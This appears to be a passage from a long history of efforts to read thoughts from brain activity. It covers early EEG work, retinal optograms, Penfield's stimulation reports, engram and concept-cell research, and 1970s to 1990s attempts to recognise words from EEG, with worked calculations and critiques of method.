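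Berger disliked the attention. He had removed a few phrases that sounded showy to him before his popular article appeared. In August he complained in his laboratory journal of "newspaper ballyhoo" and resolved to refuse popular accounts. He kept to this when The New York Times approached him in 1932 and 1934. Borck found no sign that Berger ever called his curves "brain script".

In his first report, Berger warned against high hopes of seeing mental work in the EEG. He argued that the cortex is always active and that the processes connected with consciousness are probably only a small part of its activity. A thought would therefore add only a little to a large and continuous signal.

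### Attempts at decipherment

Berger, who had come to brain waves through his search for telepathy and psychic energy, nevertheless wanted them to mean something. In 1930 he proposed that the alpha waves accompany the brain processes connected with consciousness, while the beta waves reflect the tissue's ordinary upkeep. But his own tests pointed the other way, because the alpha waves shrank when mental work began. He suggested that activity was concentrating in a small "working centre", where the waves might even be growing, while the rest of the cortex fell quiet. The idea was plausible, but he could hardly test it, because his two electrodes, one on the forehead and one on the back of the head, sampled practically the whole brain at once.

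Other results were also hard to reconcile with the idea that brain waves are a script of thought. In 1933 the anaesthetic Evipan enlarged the alpha waves of unconscious people. In 1935 Berger examined a man who had been unable to retain any new events since carbon monoxide poisoning more than nine years earlier. The man's EEG was entirely normal. An EEG that looks the same whether or not someone can form memories is unlikely to contain a transcript of their mental life.

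In 1937 Berger reversed his theory and assigned mental activity to certain fast beta waves, lasting between 11 and 24 milliseconds. Some of his best evidence came from new recordings dominated by waves at 50 cycles a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. This is the frequency of the German electricity supply, and the Viennese psychologist Hubert Rohracher pointed out in a series of letters that the recordings had picked up interference from the mains. Within a few months Berger had tested the objection, conceded it and withdrawn almost all the illustrations concerned, but he kept the theory.

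A group at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Brain Research, near Berlin, studied how electrical activity differed between areas of the cortex instead of trying to decipher the waves. The institute's directors, Cécile and Oskar Vogt, had divided the cortex into many small areas by the arrangement of their cells. Alois Kornmüller and his colleagues recorded directly from the brains of rabbits and found that the electrical pattern often changed at the same boundaries. They hoped to find an electrical signature for each area. This was useful anatomy, but such a signature would identify the area without showing what it was doing.

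Adrian took up the EEG in 1934 with Bryan Matthews. They confirmed Berger's findings and demonstrated them to the Physiological Society in Cambridge. Large waves appeared at about ten a second when the subject closed his eyes. They vanished when he did mental arithmetic and came back when he had the answer. The Spectator concluded that "thought would seem to be a negative sort of thing" (quoted by Borck).

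Adrian and Matthews traced the rhythm to the occipital lobes, at the back of the brain, which handle vision. They thought it came from cells there that beat together when there was nothing to see. They also compared it with recordings from a water beetle, in which light had a similar effect on electrical waves from the nerve cells that serve the eye. The comparison suggested that groups of nerve cells produce the rhythm when undisturbed, and that its disappearance reveals little about the task. Adrian soon moved to other research.

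Herbert Jasper, an American who visited Berger in 1935, wanted to explain each feature of the EEG by the electrical behaviour of cells. Borck judges that this programme reached a dead end. In 1938 Jasper sent Berger a Christmas card that resembled the letter the Düsseldorf newspaper had promised. It showed several lines of EEG, which began with the slow waves of a resting brain, became smaller and quicker as the sender became active, formed a readable greeting and then returned to slow waves. Jasper presumably drew the greeting by hand, and the joke relied on Berger knowing that scalp electrodes had never produced handwriting.

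The British physiologist William Grey Walter hoped that a better display would reveal the order in the curves. An EEG mixes many rhythms, and the eye cannot easily separate them. In 1943 Walter described a machine that separated them with a bank of filters, each tuned to one frequency. The machine then drew how strong each frequency had been over a short stretch of recording.

This made faint rhythms visible, but such a spectrum lists only how much of each frequency a stretch of signal contains and leaves out the order of events. A recording of a spoken sentence has exactly the same spectrum when played backwards. If the content of a thought depends on the order of events, this analysis discards it.

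Walter's next machine, the toposcope, restored the timing and added location. Built around 1950, it showed signals from different parts of the head on 22 small screens, so an observer could watch activity spread from one region to another. *Recent Progress on Microelectrodes in Neural Interfaces* credits him with developing such EEG mapping in the 1950s. Walter also suggested that the alpha rhythm might be a kind of scanning, like the beam of a television camera, that continued until the brain found a pattern. He and two colleagues reported that people with little alpha tended to think in pictures, while people with persistent alpha did not. Later studies found no dependable link, and differences in attention could explain much of what Walter and his colleagues had seen.

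Around 1950, researchers used an eight-channel recorder to take Albert Einstein's EEG while he thought about the theory of relativity. Borck calls the result not at all spectacular and finds that two decades of technical progress had made surprisingly little difference.

He calls the whole history a sequence of "largely frustrated decoding attempts". By decoding he means breaking a cipher, and in that sense he is right, because none of these researchers found signs with a fixed meaning that a reader could string together. But none of them had trained a model on examples, as people who decode brain activity do now, so their failure does not count against that method.

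### Why nobody could read the curves

The most obvious problem with reading brain waves as a script is that the alpha rhythm is strongest when a person is doing least and fades when they start to think. A regular rhythm also conveys little information. A letter is informative because a different letter could have stood in its place, but anyone who has seen ten alpha waves can make a good guess at the eleventh.

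The rhythm does carry some information, though. *The alpha rhythm* describes how, over a century, the interpretation of alpha waves shifted from idling to inhibition, the idea that they help suppress activity in regions the current task does not need. When someone attends to one side of a scene without moving her eyes, alpha usually weakens on the opposite side of the brain. Researchers can use this to classify the direction of her attention, but not to determine what she sees there.

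The second difficulty is arithmetic. A scalp electrode registers the combined effect of a great many cells. Suppose there are 1,000,000 of them and that at any moment each contributes either +1 or −1 unit of voltage. If they act independently, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical size of what is left is the square root of the number of cells:

√1,000,000 = 1,000 units.

If 10,000 of the cells, or 1%, rise and fall in step, they contribute 10,000 units at their peak. That is about ten times as much as the other 990,000 cells, which still contribute only about 1,000 units.

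This explains the result that troubled Berger, who had looked for a sign of mental effort in the signal. If the 10,000 cells fall out of sync and begin to process different parts of a problem, the total drops from about 10,000 units to about 1,000, even though every cell may be as active as before. The height of the wave depends much more on how many cells are in sync than on how active they are.

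The sum also does not show which cells took part. Suppose the thought of a red bicycle engages 10,000 cells and the thought of a blue bicycle engages a different 10,000 in the same patch of cortex. In this simple model the electrode gives the same reading for both, just as a vote total does not show who voted. Real cells lie at different depths and angles, so replacing one set with another may change the voltage slightly. A trained decoder can sometimes use such small differences, but a person looking at the curve has little chance of noticing them.

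The skull, which lies between the brain and the electrode, conducts electricity much less well than the tissue on either side of it. Current therefore spreads sideways before it reaches the scalp, and activity from neighbouring patches of brain mixes. Berger had seen part of this effect when he found weaker waves over intact bone than over a gap in the skull.

Even many electrodes and a good computer cannot, in general, undo the mixing. The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz showed why in 1853. A given arrangement of currents inside a conductor produces exactly one pattern of voltage on its surface, but many different arrangements can produce the same pattern, so the pattern does not determine the currents. Working back from the surface to the sources is called the inverse problem.

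A small example shows the difficulty. Let an electrode be twice as sensitive to patch A of the cortex as to patch B, so that

reading = 2 × A + B.

Suppose an electrode's reading is twice the activity of patch A plus the activity of patch B. If the reading is 10, A and B could be 5 and 0, 3 and 4, or 0 and 10. A second electrode in another place would supply a second equation, which would determine both values. But 64 electrodes supply at most 63 independent voltage differences, so if a researcher divides the cortex into 5,000 patches, at least 4,937 quantities remain undetermined.

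Adding electrodes cannot solve the problem completely either. Even a perfect measurement at every point on the head would miss some currents, because their effects cancel outside the tissue. For example, cells arranged in a hollow ball, all pointing outwards and equally active, would produce no voltage outside it.

Researchers choose one solution by adding assumptions, such as that only a few patches were active or that the total current was as small as possible. These assumptions can be sensible, and doctors use the resulting maps, but different assumptions can produce different maps from the same recording. An EEG recording alone is therefore not enough to determine where the activity was. Even a correct map would show only currents, and someone would still have to find out how those currents were related to bicycles.

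### What EEG proved good for

The same properties of EEG that made it fail as a brain script made it valuable in medicine. In an epileptic seizure, very large numbers of cells fire in step, and a summed signal picks up this kind of activity best. In 1935 Frederic Gibbs, Hallowell Davis and William Lennox in Boston described the EEG of brief seizures in which a person stares and stops responding. It showed a sharp spike followed by a slow wave, repeated about three times a second. Doctors could recognise the pattern by eye and use it to tell one kind of epilepsy from another. They had learned to read the curves in a limited sense, identifying a state of the brain by comparing many recordings with what they saw happen to the patient.

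Sleep suited the method for a similar reason. In the mid-1930s Alfred Loomis, a wealthy American who ran a private laboratory, and his colleagues recorded people's brain waves through whole nights. They found that sleep passes through distinct stages, with slower and larger waves as it deepens. Until then, researchers generally had to disturb sleepers to find out how deeply they were sleeping. EEG showed the depth continuously, though it could not show what a sleeper was dreaming.

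EEG was less useful in psychiatry, where Berger had hoped it would provide an objective test. He often found normal curves in patients with schizophrenia, mania or melancholia. Doctors also used EEG to locate brain tumours until scanners proved better at it, and they still use it to help confirm brain death.

Evoked responses took longer to find. These are small changes in voltage that follow a particular event, such as a click or a flash. They are hard to see because the brain's other activity is much larger. In London in the late 1940s George Dawson began to combine the recordings from many repetitions. The response comes at the same delay each time and so survives averaging, while the unrelated background is sometimes positive and sometimes negative and partly cancels. For a response of 2 microvolts (millionths of a volt) in a background of 20, the average of 400 repetitions leaves a background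 of about

20 ÷ √400 = 1 microvolt.

A response that was a tenth the size of the background is now twice its size. Hospitals use this method to test the hearing of newborn babies, who cannot report whether they heard a click. But the experimenter must be able to repeat the event hundreds of times and know exactly when it happens, and neither is possible with a passing thought.

People did eventually send messages with their alpha waves. In the 1960s Edmond Dewan, a physicist working for the US Air Force, and several volunteers learned to control their alpha rhythm, mainly by moving and focusing their eyes. A short burst of alpha stood for a dot and a long one for a dash, and with patience they could spell words in Morse code. As with the patients who imagined tennis to answer yes, the meaning came from a code agreed beforehand, not from the brain waves themselves.

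## Pictures and memories stored whole in the brain

Someone who sees a red bicycle on Monday can picture it on Friday, so her brain must have kept some trace of it. People naturally imagine this trace as a copy, like a photograph or a film. Reading her thought would then mean finding the copy and playing it back. This kind of reading needed neither radiation nor a cipher, and in the 1870s physiologists seemed to have found such a photograph.

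### The picture in the eye

The rumour that a dying person's eye stores a picture came before the science. In 1856 a medical journal's *Editorial Department* reprinted a newspaper report from Auburn, New York, about the eye of a murdered man named Beadle. According to the report, the examiners applied atropine, which widens the pupil, looked in through a powerful lens, and made out the worn figure of a man in a light coat beside a round stone. The journal found parts of the story very improbable, and *Microscopic Inspection of the Retina* carried a letter explaining that the coroner had never ordered the examination. But by 1857 an item titled *Life's Last Sight* was telling readers that the eye of a person killed instantly keeps a perfect picture of the last thing it saw.

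Six years later a photographer named Warner wrote to a London detective that a photograph of a murder victim's eyes would probably show the killer. He said he had once photographed a calf's eye and found the lines of the slaughterhouse pavement in it, but the negative had broken and the pieces were lost. *Photography and Murder* called the correspondence absurd.

In 1876 Franz Boll, a German physiologist working in Rome, discovered a purple pigment in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Anatomists had long thought the retina was colourless because light bleaches the pigment so quickly, but a living eye keeps replacing it. According to *Ophthalmology*, a notice from 1878, Boll concluded that the eye forms images by "a true photography". The notice dates the discovery to 1870, apparently by mistake.

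Wilhelm Kühne, a physiologist at Heidelberg, worked out how to fix the image. *The Deliverances of the Retina* describes the method. He kept a rabbit in the dark to let the purple build up, then faced it towards a bright window crossed by bars. After about three minutes he cut off its head, working by the yellow light of a sodium flame, and treated the retina with alum. Light from the window had bleached the purple except where the bars blocked it, leaving a plainly visible image of the window, called an optogram, on the retina.

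This experiment came closer to direct reading than any other in this history. Anyone could see the bars without training, and nothing had to be added to the image. But an optogram records the light that entered the eye, and the 1878 notice also mentions images of objects placed before the eyes after death. Since an image can form in a dead eye, having the image is not the same as seeing the object, let alone thinking about it.

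Optograms were also useless for catching murderers. A rabbit could leave a clear one because its head was held still in front of a window, but a person under attack moves her eyes several times a second, so each image falls on the retina on top of the last.

William Ayres, an American who had worked in Kühne's laboratory, found another obstacle. As *The Physiology of the Visual Purple* reports, the purple occurs only in the rods, the cells that serve vision in dim light. The cones, which serve sharp and colour vision, have none. When people look straight at something, its image falls on the fovea, a pit about 1.5 millimetres across where the cells are nearly all cones. The optical centre of the eye lies about 17 millimetres in front of the retina, so a face 22 centimetres high at a distance of 2 metres makes an image

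220 mm × 17 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 1.9 mm

high. Much of the murderer's face would therefore fall where there is little or no pigment to bleach.

Kühne had only one chance to test human eyes, in November 1880, when he obtained those of Erhard Reif, a murderer who had just been guillotined. He found a shape on the left retina, but it matched nothing Reif could have seen. Even so, in 1924 a German court admitted supposed retinal pictures of Fritz Angerstein and an axe as evidence that he had killed eight people. In 1975 the Heidelberg police had the method tested again with modern equipment. It produced sharp images in rabbits, but the investigator still rejected it for detective work.

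### A map in the visual cortex

There is also something like a picture further in, at the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In 1982 Roger Tootell and colleagues injected macaque monkeys with a radioactive form of sugar that active cells absorb but cannot break down, and showed them a flickering pattern of rings and spokes. They then removed this area, flattened it and laid slices of it on photographic film, where the rings and spokes appeared.

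They were distorted, since each half of the brain receives only the opposite half of the scene and the centre of vision takes up far more than its share of the tissue. The rings came out as roughly parallel lines. But neighbouring points in the scene mostly stayed neighbours in the brain, so the tissue contains a map of the scene. People have such a map too. Anyone who expected to find pictures in the brain was right to that extent. Researchers who reconstruct images from fMRI rely on the same map, though they also need a trained model.

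Having a map of this kind in the brain is not the same as seeing a picture. If seeing meant having a picture on a screen inside the head, something would have to look at the screen, and how it sees would still need explaining. Physiologists also find the map in anaesthetised animals, whose cells respond to light in the right places although the animals see nothing.

Vision depends less on this layout than it appears to. If every cell in the visual cortex were moved to a random new position, with its fibres stretched to keep all its old connections, it would receive and send the same signals as before, apart from small delays. There is therefore no reason to think that the animal would see differently, but Tootell's film would show a meaningless scatter of dots. The layout keeps the wiring short, which is probably why brains have it, and it happens to make the pattern recognisable to a person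 looking at the film.

The map also leaves out most of what a person thinks about a bicycle, such as whose it is and whether it needs a new tyre. Reading those thoughts would require access to the person's memories.

### Penfield's wire recorder

Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, treated severe epilepsy by removing the tissue where the seizures began. To find that tissue, and to avoid damaging speech or movement, he kept patients awake under local anaesthetic and touched the exposed cortex with a weak electric current while they told him what they felt. The biographical article *Penfield, Wilder Graves* records 1,132 such operations in his career.

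In 1934 Penfield stimulated the right temporal lobe, on the side of the brain, of a 14-year-old girl known as J. V. She cried out that many people were shouting at her for doing something wrong. When he asked who they were, she said she could hear her mother and brothers. Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, takes this to be the first of what Penfield later called experiential phenomena, in which the current made a patient aware of an earlier experience. Another patient recalled a circus travelling at night. A third heard a sound so real that he accused Penfield of secretly turning on a radio, according to W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain*.

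Penfield had good reason to be impressed. According to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation, the experiences stopped as soon as he stopped the current and returned when he restarted it. Many were trivial, which suggested that the brain recorded everything. He wrote that it was as though the current had started a wire recorder (a forerunner of the tape recorder) or a film with a soundtrack, and he claimed to have found "a permanent record of the stream of consciousness".

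These reports were rare, however. In their final summary of 1963, Penfield and his colleague Phanor Perot counted 520 patients whose temporal lobes had been stimulated. Only 40 of them (7.7%) had reported such an experience, and by a later count five of those 40 described a complete episode.

Ulric Neisser, one of the founders of cognitive psychology, rejected three inferences that Penfield had made, in a 1967 passage that Sjöberg quotes. Penfield took the experiences for memories because they felt familiar, but things can feel familiar when they are not. He took them for accurate because they were vivid, but the images people see while falling asleep can be just as vivid. He took the record for complete because it included trivial events, but remembering some trivial events does not show that none are forgotten. Neisser thought the experiences resembled dreams, which the brain puts together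 from many sources.

One of Penfield's own cases supports him. A woman heard a mother calling her little boy, somewhere in the neighbourhood where she had once lived. When Penfield stimulated the same point again, she heard the same voice, but now at a lumber yard, and she said she had never been around a lumber yard.

In 1980 Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus argued against the idea that memories are stored permanently. They had asked 169 people whether everything we learn stays in the mind for good, and 84% of those trained in psychology said it did. Some people cited Penfield's patients as a reason. But experiments had already shown that the wording of a question can change a memory, which would not happen to a recording. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident and asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and others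 how fast when they "smashed into" each other. A week later, 14% of the first group and 32% of the second remembered broken glass, though the film showed none.

Sjöberg explains how an operation could produce a false memory. On his account, when something comes to mind, people usually judge without noticing whether they are remembering or imagining it. They base this judgment on the qualities of the experience, and they can be wrong. J. V.'s surgeon was stimulating tissue next to the area that handles hearing. The current may have produced a confused noise that she tried to make sense of, and the surgeon's questions may have helped her settle on her family.

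Several findings fit this account. Curot, Busigny and colleagues (2017), in *Memory scrutinized through electrical brain stimulation*, reviewed 80 years of such reports and found that most contained little detail and only a few concerned a particular event. Sjöberg points out that all their cases of remembered music or voices came from stimulation close to the hearing area. He also describes an experiment by Itzhak Fried and colleagues, who tested patients' memory for faces and lines during surgery. Stimulating the same part of the temporal lobe while patients tried to remember made them more likely to pick faces and lines they had never been shown.

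Surgeons still operate on awake patients to remove brain tumours, but in half a century none has published a case like J. V.'s from those operations. One possible reason is that they don't ask patients about such experiences. The highest recorded rate of flashbacks comes from a trial in which doctors hoped to improve memory by stimulating the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus. Of the 42 people with Alzheimer's disease in the trial, 20 reported flashbacks. One man remembered helping somebody find something on his property, and at a higher voltage he added that it had been at night, around Halloween. The treatment produced no stable improvement in the patients' memory test scores.

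As Sjöberg accepts, none of this proves that the experiences were false, because nobody has an independent record of the events to compare them with. The findings of Curot and colleagues also partly support Penfield's view. The kind of memory depended on where the brain was stimulated, and only stimulating the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, produced memories of particular events. So stimulation probably does sometimes bring back real memories, but in fragments.

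Even if Penfield's electrode had played back a memory perfectly, he could not have read it himself. He learned what his patients were experiencing because they told him. The electrode put current into the brain, and only the patient's own brain could turn the result into voices and a circus.

### Lashley's search for the memory trace

If the brain keeps a recording, cutting out the right piece of tissue should erase it. In 1904 the German zoologist Richard Semon named the lasting trace of an experience the engram, and the American psychologist Karl Lashley later spent decades looking for it. He trained rats to run mazes, destroyed parts of their cortex and tested them again. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* reports that the rats' performance depended on how much cortex he had removed and hardly at all on where, so he inferred that a memory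 is spread throughout the cortex. He eventually compared the search to *The Hunting of the Snark*, Lewis Carroll's poem about the pursuit of a creature that may not exist, according to *An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias*.

Lashley's experiments rule out the idea that a rat's memory of a maze is stored in one small part of the cortex, but he concluded more than they showed. A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own turns. If each of these depends on a different region, any lesion will remove part of what the rat knows, and a larger lesion will remove more, even if each part is stored in a definite place. He also left structures beneath the cortex largely intact.

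Penfield ran into the same difficulty. Patients could still remember an experience after he had removed the tissue whose stimulation had brought it back, so the record could not be there. Slovaronline's *Cortical probing and hallucinations* quotes him as placing the record in a centre some distance away, probably in the upper brainstem, but nobody has found it there.

Researchers have since found engrams of a more modest kind. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues gave mice electric shocks in one box and tagged the cells in the hippocampus that were active at the time. When they switched those cells on with light in a different box, the mice froze, a sign of fear. This is good evidence that a particular group of cells can bring a memory back. But the researchers knew which memory it was because they had given the shocks, and nothing in the cells resembled a box. The review of amnesias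 adopts the psychologist Morris Moscovitch's definition, in which an engram is "not yet a memory", only a physical condition for one. Engrams also change. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* describes how animals update some memories and lose others as their surroundings change.

### One cell for each idea

A brain could also store a thing whole without a picture, if it had one cell that fired only for that thing. Someone reading the brain would only need a list of which cell fired for which thing and a way to see which cells were firing.

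The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joke that Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told his students around 1969. In the joke, a surgeon discovers the brain cells that respond only to one's mother. The surgeon removes them from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel, who still understands mothers in general but can't grasp what anyone means by his own mother. Encouraged, the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells.

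In 1967, two years earlier, the Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski had proposed something similar in earnest. He argued that the brain contains "gnostic units", cells that each stand for one familiar thing, such as a particular face, and that units for similar things lie together. He had good evidence from patients with brain damage, some of whom can no longer recognise faces but can still recognise objects, as one would expect if the cells for faces had their own region. He also supposed that each thing has several units, so that losing one cell would not stop a person from recognising it. Soon afterwards, Charles Gross and colleagues found cells in the temporal lobes of monkeys that responded best to hands, and later found others that responded to faces.

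The most striking evidence came in 2005 from Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues, who recorded brain cells in people with epilepsy as they looked at photographs of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. The patients already had electrodes in and around the hippocampus so that doctors could locate their seizures. One cell responded to seven different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost nothing else. Another responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. The team recorded from 993 units (single cells, or a few cells too close together to separate), of which 132 responded to at least one picture and 51 responded to different views of the same person or thing.

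Researchers now call these concept cells. They are the best case for this view, because a single cell can tell an observer something about what a person has in mind. But Quiroga and colleagues rejected the idea of one cell per concept, and a rough calculation shows one of their reasons. The region they recorded from has very roughly a billion cells. If each concept had only one cell, then a team that sampled 1,000 cells and showed 100 pictures should expect to find

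1,000 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.0001

matches, or one match in 10,000 such studies. They found 51 in one study, so each concept must engage a great many cells.

Konorski allowed for spare copies, so that alone does not contradict his theory. The other reason, which is harder to reconcile with it, is that some of the cells responded to more than one thing. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*, and another cell responded to both the Eiffel Tower and the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A patient sees only about a hundred pictures in a session, so a cell that responds to two of them probably responds to many others that the patient was not shown. The team later estimated that each cell responds to 50 to 150 of the 10,000 to 30,000 things a typical adult can recognise.

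The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected in 2009 that a cell might stand for Aniston alone and still respond a little to Kudrow because the two are associated. This is hard to rule out, since nobody can show a patient everything she knows. But even if he was right, researchers could not read the thought directly from the cell. Its pulses look like any other cell's, and the researchers connected them with Aniston by showing the patient photographs of her.

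### Codes that share their cells

The alternative to one cell per item is a distributed code, in which each item has its own pattern over many cells and each cell takes part in many items. Take ten cells, each of which is either on or off. If every item has a cell to itself, ten cells can represent ten items. If every different pattern of on and off can stand for an item, the number is

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2¹⁰ = 1,024,

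or 1,023 if having every cell off means that there is no item at all. With 20 cells the comparison is 20 against more than a million.

If every pattern stood for an item, a single faulty cell would turn one item into another. A brain can guard against this by using fewer patterns and keeping them well apart. Ten cells, for example, allow 72 patterns such that any two differ in at least three cells. If one cell goes wrong, the damaged pattern is still closer to the right item's pattern than to any other. Giving each item a single cell would be far less safe, because losing the cell would mean losing the item, and ten cells could represent only ten items.

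Concept cells suggest a compromise in which only a small share of the cells is active for any one item. If exactly three of the ten cells switch on for each item, the code can represent 120 items, because there are 120 ways to choose three cells out of ten. For example, cells 2, 5 and 9 could stand for a red bicycle and cells 2, 5 and 7 for a blue one.

A researcher whose electrode reaches only cell 2 sees it switch on. Cell 2 belongs to 36 of the 120 items, so she can rule out the other 84. If she can also see cell 5, eight items remain, including both bicycles, and she can tell which colour the bicycle is only by seeing cell 9 too. Someone recording from a person's hippocampus faces roughly the same problem, except that the numbers are enormously larger and the electrodes reach about one cell in a million. Artificial networks often represent items in a similar way, with each unit contributing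 to many of them.

Seeing all ten cells would still not be enough, because cells 2, 5 and 9 don't look like a bicycle and aren't red. The researcher would have to learn from examples what the pattern stands for, and start again with a person whose brain used cells 1, 4 and 8 instead.

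## Words recognised from brain patterns, 1960s to 2000s

A computer can learn from examples what each brain pattern stands for, a task too tedious for a person. From the 1960s some researchers supposed that each word has its own electrical pattern in the brain, which recurs whenever a person thinks the word. If so, a computer could store the patterns for many words and look up each new recording among them.

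This view required less than brain script had, since nobody needed to read the patterns by eye. But each word had to produce much the same pattern every time, and patterns for different words had to differ by more than the normal variation between recordings. A dictionary that worked for everyone would also need the patterns to be the same in different people.

Researchers had good reasons to try recognising words from brain patterns. Averaged scalp recordings had shown that clicks and flashes produce repeatable responses. Engineers had also built machines that recognised a few spoken words by comparing them with stored examples, even though nobody says a word exactly the same way twice.

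### Messages by agreement

The first people to send words to a computer by EEG used no such dictionary. They sent Morse code with their alpha rhythm, as Dewan (1967) reported in *Occipital Alpha Rhythm Eye Position and Lens Accommodation*. A 2003 US patent, *Communication and control by means of brainwave and other processes*, gives the details. Three people turned their eyes as far up as was comfortable to produce alpha waves, and focused on something close to stop them. A computer timed the bursts and printed the letters. The best sender took over 12 minutes to send the alphabet and got 22 of the 26 letters right, which is about 34 seconds per correct letter. The senders made some errors because they lost count of their dots and dashes, and several hours of sending exhausted them.

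In *Toward Direct Brain-Computer Communication* (1973), Vidal proposed using EEG signals to communicate with a computer or control a device such as an artificial limb. He later built a system in which a user steered through a maze on a screen by looking at one of four points around a flashing pattern. The flash produced a slightly different response at the back of the head for each point. Vidal removed the electrical signals of eye movements so that they could not control the steering, as the review *Brain computer interfaces for communication and control* (2011) notes, but the system still depended on where the user looked.

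The meaning again came from a code agreed beforehand, so neither man's computer had to find a word in the brain. Later spelling systems for paralysed people worked the same way.

### Templates for silent words

Lawrence Pinneo and David Hall, at the Stanford Research Institute in California, set out to build the dictionary. ARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the project with about $338,000 from 1972 to 1975. Pinneo (1975), in *Feasibility Study for Design of a Biocybernetic Communication System*, explains that they took verbal thinking to be silent speech, so they expected similar brain activity whether someone thought a word or said it. They also hoped people would one day converse with computers at the speed of thought.

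They began by having three women each read 15 items aloud, ten times in each of two sessions. Five items were short words, such as "tip" and "cool". The other ten were five longer words, such as "schoolboy", each included twice, once with the stress on the first syllable and once with it on the second. Four electrodes on the scalp recorded EEG, and two on the face recorded the activity of the speech muscles.

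For each item and electrode, the computer averaged the ten recordings into a template. It then compared each single recording with all 15 templates and chose the one with the smallest difference:

difference = √(average of (recording − template)²).

Suppose a recording has the values 2, 5 and 3 at three moments, the template for "tip" has 2, 4 and 4, and the template for "cool" has 5, 5 and 0. The recording differs from the "tip" template by √(2 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.8 and from the "cool" template by √(18 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.4, so the computer chooses "tip". Before comparing a recording with the template for its own word, the computer removed that recording from the average so that it wasn't partly comparing the recording with itself.

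A guess among 15 items is right about 7% of the time. The computer did better than this with both kinds of recording, but the score depended heavily on where the templates came from:

| Source of the templates | Face muscles | EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, same session | 74% | 33% |
| Same person, other session | 62% | 24% |
| Another person | 39% | 9% |

The EEG dictionary became less accurate over the week to a month between sessions. It scored 9% when used on another woman, which Pinneo judged to be no better than chance. Muscle recordings did better than EEG in every comparison, and adding the EEG to them lowered the score within a session from 74% to 65%.

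The EEG score may have come partly from muscles. Scalp electrodes also pick up currents from the face and jaw, and saying "cool" moves the lips differently from saying "tip". *Brain wave recognition of words* (Suppes, Lu and Han, 1997) reports that later work traced the scalp signals that precede and accompany speech mainly to the speech muscles.

Pinneo's experiment with similar words fits this explanation. Using EEG templates, the computer often confused "ban", "pan" and "man", which all begin with closed lips, but it was better at telling "fan" from them. Five people also said "write", "right", "rite" and the meaningless syllable "rit". From the EEG, the computer made 0.30 correct choices for every time it mistook one of these four for another. Choosing among the four at random would give one correct choice for every three mistakes, or 0.33, so the EEG gave no sign of which word the speaker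 meant.

Results improved when people said the words in phrases, such as "the right of", and Pinneo took this as evidence that the EEG reflected meaning. But there were only three phrases, and one began with "to" instead of "the", so the task was easier. Results from the muscle recordings also improved.

The project tested two women who read words silently. The first read five different words, and the computer recognised 27% of her silent readings and 29% of her readings aloud, where guessing would give 20%. The researchers then smoothed her recordings, picked out the response in each one by eye and shifted the recordings in time until they matched best. The score for silent reading rose to 62%. The second woman read six different words, and at first her results were no better than chance. After the same processing, the scores reported for one of her electrodes average 18%, where guessing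 would give 17%.

The shifting may have produced some of the first woman's improvement. Even random recordings, sorted into groups, will look more alike within each group if a researcher shifts each one to match the others in its group as well as possible. In a later experiment, the average score was 29% when a computer aligned the recordings and 61% when people did it by eye. Pinneo concluded that computers needed to imitate the human eye. But the people knew which recordings belonged together, and may have made them more alike. Hiding the words from whoever aligned the recordings would have shown which explanation was right.

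The last stage worked in real time, with 31 people over 140 sessions. Most used seven commands, such as "left", "up" and "stop", chosen so that a person could steer either a dot on a screen or a video camera pointed at a group of chimpanzees. Average scores over all the words were mostly between 20% and 29%, compared with 14% for guessing. One person typically scored in the high 70s or the 80s.

Some words scored 100%, and Pinneo argued that this could not be chance. But a high score for one word means little by itself. A computer that answered "up" on every trial would score 100% for "up" and 14% overall without using the EEG.

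Pinneo considered communication by EEG feasible, but he put the overall averages at about 35% for spoken words and 27% for silent ones, and wrote that EEG was "not adequate for the design of a practical operating system" without more research. In 1974, Time's *Mind-Reading Computer* had told readers that a computer "can, in a very real sense, read human minds". Pinneo had encouraged such claims a little by speculating to the magazine about "thinking caps" that would help people with their tax returns and marriages. In 2002 the review *Brain-computer interfaces for communication and control* was still urging researchers to avoid "hyperbolic and often misleading media attention".

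### Thinking the same word ten times

The philosopher Patrick Suppes and his colleagues at Stanford University got much better results in the 1990s, partly by averaging recordings. In their 1997 study, seven men heard the words "first", "second", "third", "yes", "no", "right" and "left" 100 times each in random order. Five of the men also saw words on a screen and said them silently. For each word, the researchers made a template from half of the recordings and divided the other half into five groups of ten. They averaged each group into one test sample, giving 35 in all, and the computer matched each sample to the closest template.

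Guessing would be right 14% of the time. The best results for each person ranged from 34% to 97%. The top score was for heard words, and the highest for silent words was 91%. Suppes and colleagues also recorded from muscles near the mouth and throat. When the men were listening or speaking silently, no muscle sensor did better than the best brain sensor, so muscle activity is unlikely to explain the strongest results.

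The averaging makes these scores hard to compare with scores for single thoughts. An average of ten recordings has only about a third of the background activity of a single recording, but a user would have to think "yes" ten times to produce it. When the researchers tested single recordings from the man who had scored 91%, the computer recognised between 39% and 46% of them. These lower scores are still three times the chance rate, and they are more relevant to reading a thought as it happens.

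The researchers also chose the best sensor for each person after seeing the results. If 16 sensors all performed at chance, the best of them would typically classify about 9 of 35 samples correctly, or 26%. Suppes and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics, but not for their choice of electrical filter. They tried many filters on the same samples and kept whichever gave the highest score. It would be safer to choose both the sensor and the filter using one set of recordings and report the score on another. Choosing them after seeing the results could explain a good part of the study's lowest scores, but not a score of 97%.

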